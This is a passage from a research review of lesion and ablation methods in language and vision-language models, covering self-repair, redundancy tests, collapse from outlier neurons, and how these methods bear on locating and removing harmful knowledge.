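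A rescue experiment in Chameleon-7B gives reason to take the second possibility seriously. After the layer-5 lesion, adding activity along the visual direction at layer 6 raised navigation from 34.0% to 42.0%, a gain of 8.0 points, but adding the same amount along random directions raised it by 6.8 points on average. Zhang and colleagues report no comparison with random directions for BAGEL, so its rescue is weak evidence for a second copy. Amplifying 16 random directions in BAGEL by the same amount would help settle whether a second copy exists.

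### Using the method on dangerous knowledge

Only the study's method is relevant to harmful capabilities. Its lesions targeted spatial reasoning, and a navigation question contains all the information needed to answer it, so worse performance on these questions isn't evidence of where a model stores facts about pathogens or explosives.

To apply the method to such facts, researchers could start with a text model and a vision-language model built from it, disable refusal in both, and ask them the same short factual questions in text. They would then remove the visual direction from each model and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop on harmless questions of equal difficulty. If accuracy fell only in the vision-language model, that would suggest image training had changed how it stores or retrieves the facts. They would also need a third model, trained further on the captions and other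 text from the multimodal data but not the images, because a model can learn a dangerous fact from a caption alone.

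## Ablations that are compensated and ablations that damage everything

Researchers use the drop in a model's score after an ablation to estimate how much the removed component contributed, but the estimate can be too low or too high. The rest of the model may compensate for the loss, so that an important component seems not to matter. A developer could then overlook part of a harmful capability. The ablation may also disrupt the model so widely that the component seems to hold whatever ability the researcher happened to test. In that case, a developer could announce that a harmful capability has been removed when the model has also lost basic abilities such as writing a sentence.

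### Direct and total effects

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, and the last step converts that total into a logit, a raw score, for every possible next token. Researchers can therefore calculate how much a component's own output adds to the logit of the right answer, which is its direct effect. Its total effect is the change in that logit when they ablate the component and let later components respond.

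Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two:

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

In their example, an attention head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right answer, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$. Invented numbers for the other components show two ways this could happen:

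| Contribution to the logit | Intact | No response | Second head adds more | Late layer subtracts less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablated head | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second head | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Late layer | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Total | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The cases in the last two columns have the same total, so you can't tell from the model's output which one happened. Only the first of these two cases looks like a second component taking over.

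### How researchers found self-repair

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) expected the total effect of ablating a layer to be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablation should also disrupt the later layers that use its output. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated a layer by replacing its output with the output it had produced for other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect.

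McGrath and colleagues observed both kinds of compensation in the table. When they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Late layers of neurons also suppressed the most likely answer less than before. Together, the two changes restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest.

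An earlier explanation for this compensation was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. But the developers hadn't used dropout for this model. McGrath and colleagues found it puzzling that a model would devote parameters to compensating for damage that never occurs in use. They guessed that training might occasionally break a component by accident, which would favor networks that have a substitute.

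Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They found self-repair in several families of models, but the repair was incomplete and very noisy. For the same head, self-repair could be almost absent on one token and exceed the head's original effect on another, so that ablating the head improved the prediction. They concluded that no single mechanism was likely to explain self-repair.

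One of the mechanisms they found involves no other component at all. Before converting the running total into logits, the model divides it by a number $S$ that reflects its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and everything left over grows:

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

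If the right answer has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by $0.30-0.51=-0.21$. A 2% rescaling produced nearly all the self-repair in Rushing and Nanda's example. They estimated that rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair overall.

### Counterweights in the intact model

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that some components oppose others all the time, and that when a researcher removes a component, its opponents have less to oppose, so their opposition weakens. They attribute much of the apparent repair after an ablation to this weakening rather than to a reaction to damage.

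Deletion alone can't test this idea, because it only compares the model with and without the component. Ahmad and colleagues varied the amount of damage. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and paired each statement with one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the verdict. They then varied the core's activity along a scale $\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$ the core has its normal activity, at $\lambda=-1$ it has the activity that goes with the opposite verdict, and at $\lambda=0$ its activity is halfway between the two and favours neither verdict.

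Within that range, the contribution $E$ of a later component to the right verdict was close to a straight line:

$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda.$$

If $\gamma$ is negative, the component is a counterweight. For example, a component with an own contribution of 1 and a $\gamma$ of −3 contributes $1-3=-2$ in the intact model, so it works against the right answer. It contributes −0.5 at $\lambda=0.5$ and +1 with the core at zero. A substitute that stayed off until the core failed would still contribute −2 at $\lambda=0.5$. Someone who only deleted the core would miss this difference and could mistake the change from −2 to +1 for substitution.

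Of 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to three doses and used it to predict the component's response at two doses in between, with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. They could tell from the weights alone which components "read" from the direction in which the core writes, and these tended to have steeper slopes. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the effect here, perhaps because swapping in the activity for the opposite verdict doesn't necessarily shrink the running total as deletion does.

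Counterweights may be less common elsewhere, because the evidence comes from one task and one answer token, and the researchers picked components associated with words for truth and falsehood. They also tested GPT-2 on the name-completion task that Chen and colleagues used, the task from which the idea of backup heads came. Seven of the ten heads they could test followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights.

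*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) complicates this reading. It splits repair into three parts: a change in normalization, less suppression from heads that push down words the model is already predicting, and a backup response from the rest of the model. With ten heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, the backup response supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair. With twenty or more ablated, it was at least twice as large as the effect of reduced suppression. Suppressing heads therefore don't explain the repair on their own. But the backup response could include other kinds of counterweights, so the result doesn't refute Ahmad and colleagues.

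The distinction matters for locating a harmful capability. If an answer survives an ablation only because another component now subtracts less from it, its survival isn't evidence of redundant storage, since that component holds no second copy. A straight line with a negative slope doesn't rule out redundancy either. A component with its own access to a fact would also follow such a line if it always supplied whatever the core left out. That component would be a backup even though it is active in the intact model.

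### Testing for redundancy with two lesions

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that measurements of single components in an intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part. Removing either one alone may leave the output unchanged, as with the pair of weights that Orgad and colleagues' pruning method would overlook. The difference appears only when the main component has been removed.

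GPT-2 shows compensation on a name-completion task, in which three attention heads normally write the right name. Gong and colleagues found that the right name's logit exceeded the wrong name's by 2.57 in the intact model and still by 2.29 with those heads ablated. The combined direct effect of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68 after the ablation. Ablating both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

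They also removed the three main heads while holding the eight backup heads at their original output, which caused a further drop of 0.57. This shows that the change in the backup heads sustains the answer. It doesn't show whether they are dormant backups or counterweights, because freezing them would block either response. But with a direct effect of 0.57 in the intact model, these heads are hardly dormant, so the two accounts may be more similar than their terms suggest.

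A test for redundancy therefore compares the combined lesion with random ones. In this invented example, a model starts with 80% of a set of dangerous questions right, and with 80% on unrelated questions. The columns show what three kinds of model might score:

| Condition | A and B are redundant | Both are irrelevant | Any two lesions are too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion A | 78 | 78 | 78 |
| Lesion B | 79 | 79 | 79 |
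| A and B | 20 | 77 | 20 |
| A and a random lesion matched to B | 77 | 77 | 22 |
| B and a random lesion matched to A | 78 | 78 | 21 |
| A and B, unrelated questions | 78 | 78 | 25 |

The combined lesion picks out the model with irrelevant parts, but only the random lesions and the unrelated questions separate redundancy from general fragility.

Matching by size alone is a weak control, because a random lesion of the same size usually does much less damage. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the real set in depth, damage to the task and shift in the model's output. They then ranked the remaining heads by how much more damage removing each one caused once a given set was gone. With the real set removed, a known backup ranked above another head 94% of the time. With the matched sets removed, it did so 40% of the time, no better than chance,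 so the backups were responding to the loss of those particular heads and not to damage in general.

Accuracy can also create the appearance of redundancy. Suppose the right answer leads by 1.5 logits, and A and B each contribute 1. Accuracy stays at 100% after losing either component, because the lead is still 0.5, but falls to zero after losing both, because the lead is then −0.5. The two effects simply add up, and neither component replaced the other. If the components were redundant, losing both should reduce the lead by more than the sum of the separate reductions. Orgad and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter Qwen model would be a good candidate for this measurement, because it produced harmful answers after pruning in either half of its layers but hardly any after pruning in both.

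Testing every pair of components takes a lot of compute, but ranking components after one known lesion takes only two tests per candidate. The method needs a good first lesion, though, and works less well where nobody already knows the answer. Gong and colleagues' ranking agreed with a separate measure of repair in eleven of twelve other tests across four groups of mechanisms, but the average correlation over the twelve was only 0.12.

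In a vision-language model, the researcher would run the whole design with both text and picture questions. Suppose lesioning A lowers neither score, lesioning B leaves text at 79% but lowers pictures to 30%, and lesioning both lowers text to 20%. Then B normally handles picture questions and can also take over from A on text questions. Lesioning B alone would have suggested that B was a store used only for pictures.

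### Compensation and recovery

People's brains change as they recover from damage, over days, months or years. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* cites people who had a whole hemisphere removed early in life to treat epilepsy and still developed close to normal cognitive abilities. By the time a neuropsychologist tests such a person, the remaining hemisphere has had years to develop functions that the missing one might have performed.

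Self-repair in a language model happens while the model computes its next token. The later layers apply the same weights as before to a different input. The compensation disappears as soon as the researcher restores the missing component.

Relearning, as in the small networks that researchers damaged on purpose, is closer to a patient's recovery than self-repair is. Testing a model immediately after the lesion avoids relearning but not self-repair, which happens before the model answers. Researchers can instead hold the later components at their original outputs and measure how much of the answer depended on those components' response to the lesion.

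Self-repair also weakens the assumption that ablating a component only removes that component's contribution to the model's answers. The remaining components may behave quite differently after the ablation.

### Lesions that collapse the whole model

In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) looked for the smallest set of neurons whose masking would stop a vision-language model from producing meaningful text. They ranked neurons using pictures of ten kinds of object and the prompt "Describe the object in this image", then masked the top-ranked ones a few at a time.

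Masking four neurons in LLaVA-1.5's language model made it write nothing or repeat meaningless strings. The same four neurons, two in the second layer and two in the second-last, had this effect for all ten kinds of object. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, rose from between 2 and 3 to more than 10,000. Masking four randomly chosen neurons had a negligible effect.

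InstructBLIP needed at least 1,000 neurons, and 14,400 when the pictures showed trains. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that InstructBLIP is more robust than LLaVA. But they ranked LLaVA's neurons by activity alone and InstructBLIP's by activity multiplied by a gradient, so some of the difference may come from the ranking. They acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set of neurons.

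Lesions to the visual components left LLaVA fluent but made it describe the wrong things. Masking about 17% to 30% of its vision encoder, or 61% to 97% of its projection layer, made its descriptions match the pictures about as poorly as random captions would, while perplexity rose no more than fivefold. Lu and colleagues call the contrast with the language lesion a dissociation. It is a single dissociation, because visual lesions spared language but the language lesion damaged everything, including responses to text-only input.

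This model would score zero on a test of dangerous knowledge in both modalities, which is the result we would expect from losing an amodal store. Nobody would conclude that four neurons hold everything LLaVA knows about explosives, but the random control doesn't rule that out. It shows that these four neurons are unusual, not that they have anything to do with explosives. Only questions on other subjects would show that the model had lost its knowledge of those subjects too.

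Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*. They studied which parts of a model make its internal activity useful for predicting brain scans of people listening to a story in English, Chinese or French. Setting to zero the top 1% of the parameters that mattered in all three languages raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. The lesioned model therefore predicted text far worse than random guessing from its whole vocabulary, which would give a perplexity of about 152,000.

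Across models, the lesion reduced the accuracy of the brain predictions by 60%. Cui and colleagues infer that the parameters form a shared core for language. But a model in that state would be unlikely to predict anything well, so this result is weak evidence about what those parameters do. Their lesions to parameters important for one language are easier to interpret, because the models largely continued to work and the brain predictions became less accurate mainly for speakers of that language.

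### What to put in place of the missing activity

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, suggest how a lesion can do so much harm. Some neurons, called outliers, have activations up to 20 times as large as those of other neurons in the same layer. Even storing their values less precisely can ruin a model. LLaVA's four neurons may well be outliers, since Lu and colleagues chose them for their large activations.

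There are three common ways to ablate a neuron. Zero ablation sets its activity to zero. Mean ablation uses its average over many inputs, and resample ablation uses its activity on some other input. Suppose an outlier's activity is 21 for true statements and 19 for false ones. Everything it conveys is in that difference of 2, and the later layers have only ever received values near 20. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, a replacement value $v$ corresponds to a dose of

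$$\lambda=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta},$$

where $m$ is the midpoint, here 20, and $\Delta$ is the activity for the opposite verdict minus the normal activity. For a true statement, $\Delta=19-21=-2$.

| Replacement | Value | Dose $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | +1 |
| Mean | 20 | 0 |
| Another true statement | 21 | +1 |
| A false statement | 19 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −20 |

Mean ablation removes the neuron's information but keeps its usual level of activity. Zero ablation sends the later layers a value twenty times as far from the midpoint as any they normally receive, which may be enough to make them fail even if the neuron's information was unimportant.

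Mean ablation has a similar problem. If a neuron is always either off (0) or on (10), its mean might be 5, a value it never takes. Resample ablation uses a value the neuron does take, but the result depends on which input that value comes from. In the table, a value from another true statement removes nothing, while one from a false statement pushes the model toward the wrong answer. McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 prompts because individual replacements varied so much.

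The choice of ablation method also affects self-repair. Rushing and Nanda studied one attention head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it mattered most. The rescaling step amplified the remaining logits on 91% of these tokens after resample ablation, 99% after mean ablation and 100% after zero ablation. Zero ablation can therefore exaggerate both the damage and the repair.

Researchers who prune weights have fewer replacement values to choose from than those who ablate activations. A weight is the same for every input, so Hanna and colleagues know of no method that replaces it with its value on another input. Orgad and colleagues set weights to zero, but their models kept most of their general knowledge, so damage to the whole model can't explain the loss of harmful answers.

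### The dispute over a language network

Certain regions of the human brain respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of invented words. People with damage confined to these regions can lose much of their language and still do arithmetic. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) looked for a counterpart in language models, using the same test as neuroscientists. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 lists of invented words, and selected the 1% of units whose activity was most reliably higher for sentences, which is about 1,300 of the 131,072 units in Llama-3.1-8B.

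When they set those units to zero, the models could no longer continue "The quick brown fox". Mistral-7B produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". When they instead set the same number of random units to zero, most of the models still finished the sentence correctly. Averaged over ten models, ablating just 0.125% of the units clearly lowered scores on three sets of language tests, while ablating as many random units made little difference. AlKhamissi and colleagues concluded that language models have specialised units for language, as the brain does.

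Hanna and colleagues reject the inference. They argue that a search for differences in activity is likely to select outliers, and that setting outliers to zero would ruin a model whatever their function. The random lesions don't rule this out, because if a model has only a few outliers, a random 1% of its units will usually include none of them.

Part of the objection is weaker than it sounds, because AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked the units by a *t*-statistic, which divides the difference between two averages by a measure of how much the values vary. Multiplying a unit's activity by 20 multiplies both by 20, so large activity alone gives a unit no advantage. An outlier could still have made the list if it responded consistently to sentences. Hanna and colleagues didn't repeat the lesion without the outliers or with mean ablation, either of which would help to settle the question.

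Evidence that doesn't depend on the lesion also suggests that the units are specialised. They responded more to sentences than to code or equations, and small sets of them predicted brain activity better than random units did. But the original claim was about causes, and the study provides only half of the causal evidence that the patients do. AlKhamissi and colleagues accept that the lesioned models could not do any task presented in words, so there was no way to tell whether the models' arithmetic had survived, as the patients' had.

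A vision-language model seems to avoid this difficulty, since it can receive a problem as a picture. In an article from his university, EPFL, AlKhamissi asks whether such a model would show the same deficit when it read text in an image, and whether it could still recognise objects or do mathematics presented visually. Lu and colleagues' results suggest caution. If the lesion includes neurons that the backbone needs for any output, all of these abilities will fail together, and the test will not show how the model organises language.

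Hanna and colleagues compared the circuits, or sets of connections, that five models used for ten tasks. Five tasks were about the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five were about using it, such as naming a country's capital. They tested each circuit with resample ablation rather than zero ablation. Pairs of circuits for form had a median overlap of 0.15, hardly more than the 0.11 between a circuit for form and one for use, so there was no single shared network for form. Yet circuits for form did better on other tasks about form than on tasks about use. The models may therefore have some common mechanisms for grammar that a count of shared connections doesn't reveal.

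### Lesions chosen on one task and tested on others

Stronger controls can address both objections to the language-network lesions. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) extends the search for specialised units to mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs, in 11 language models and five vision-language models. It compares each lesion with lesions of random units and of the units least active during the task. Lesioning other units with equally large activity would test the outlier explanation more directly.

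*Modular Cognitive Architecture* goes further by using every lesion as a control for the others. To choose the neurons for each task, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed in one detail, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". They found the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most to the difference between the two answers, then gave those neurons their activity from the other prompt in the pair. Six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters lost an average of 25.9% of accuracy on other tasks of the same kind and 2.5% on tasks of other kinds. The reasoning lesions varied a good deal:

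| Neurons chosen for | Loss on tasks of the same kind | Loss on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The researchers chose the neurons using one task and measured scores on others, so the losses don't follow from how they chose the neurons. A general collapse would have lowered every score. The pattern was similar with mean and zero ablation, so it doesn't depend on the replacement value.

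The lesions for language tasks mostly spared reasoning, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues' lesion damaged the model too badly for its reasoning to be tested. The two studies probably removed different things. A neuron that a model needs for reading any sentence will respond in much the same way to "the key" and "the keys", so comparing the two prompts picks out only neurons for particular points of grammar. The model avoids a collapse partly because this method spares the neurons that all the tasks require.

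It could miss a shared store of dangerous knowledge for the same reason, if both questions in a pair drew on that store in the same way. The small losses for social reasoning may mean that the chosen neurons matter little or that others compensated for them. The study did not combine lesions to find out.

In a multimodal version, researchers could pair questions about two dangerous substances, choose neurons using the written names, and swap those neurons' activity between the two questions. They would then ask about the same substances using pictures, and about harmless substances in both forms. If only the answers to the written questions about dangerous substances got worse, they would still have to repeat the picture questions after disabling the most likely backups, because the surviving knowledge could be a separate store for pictures or a second copy that the model can use for either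 kind of question.
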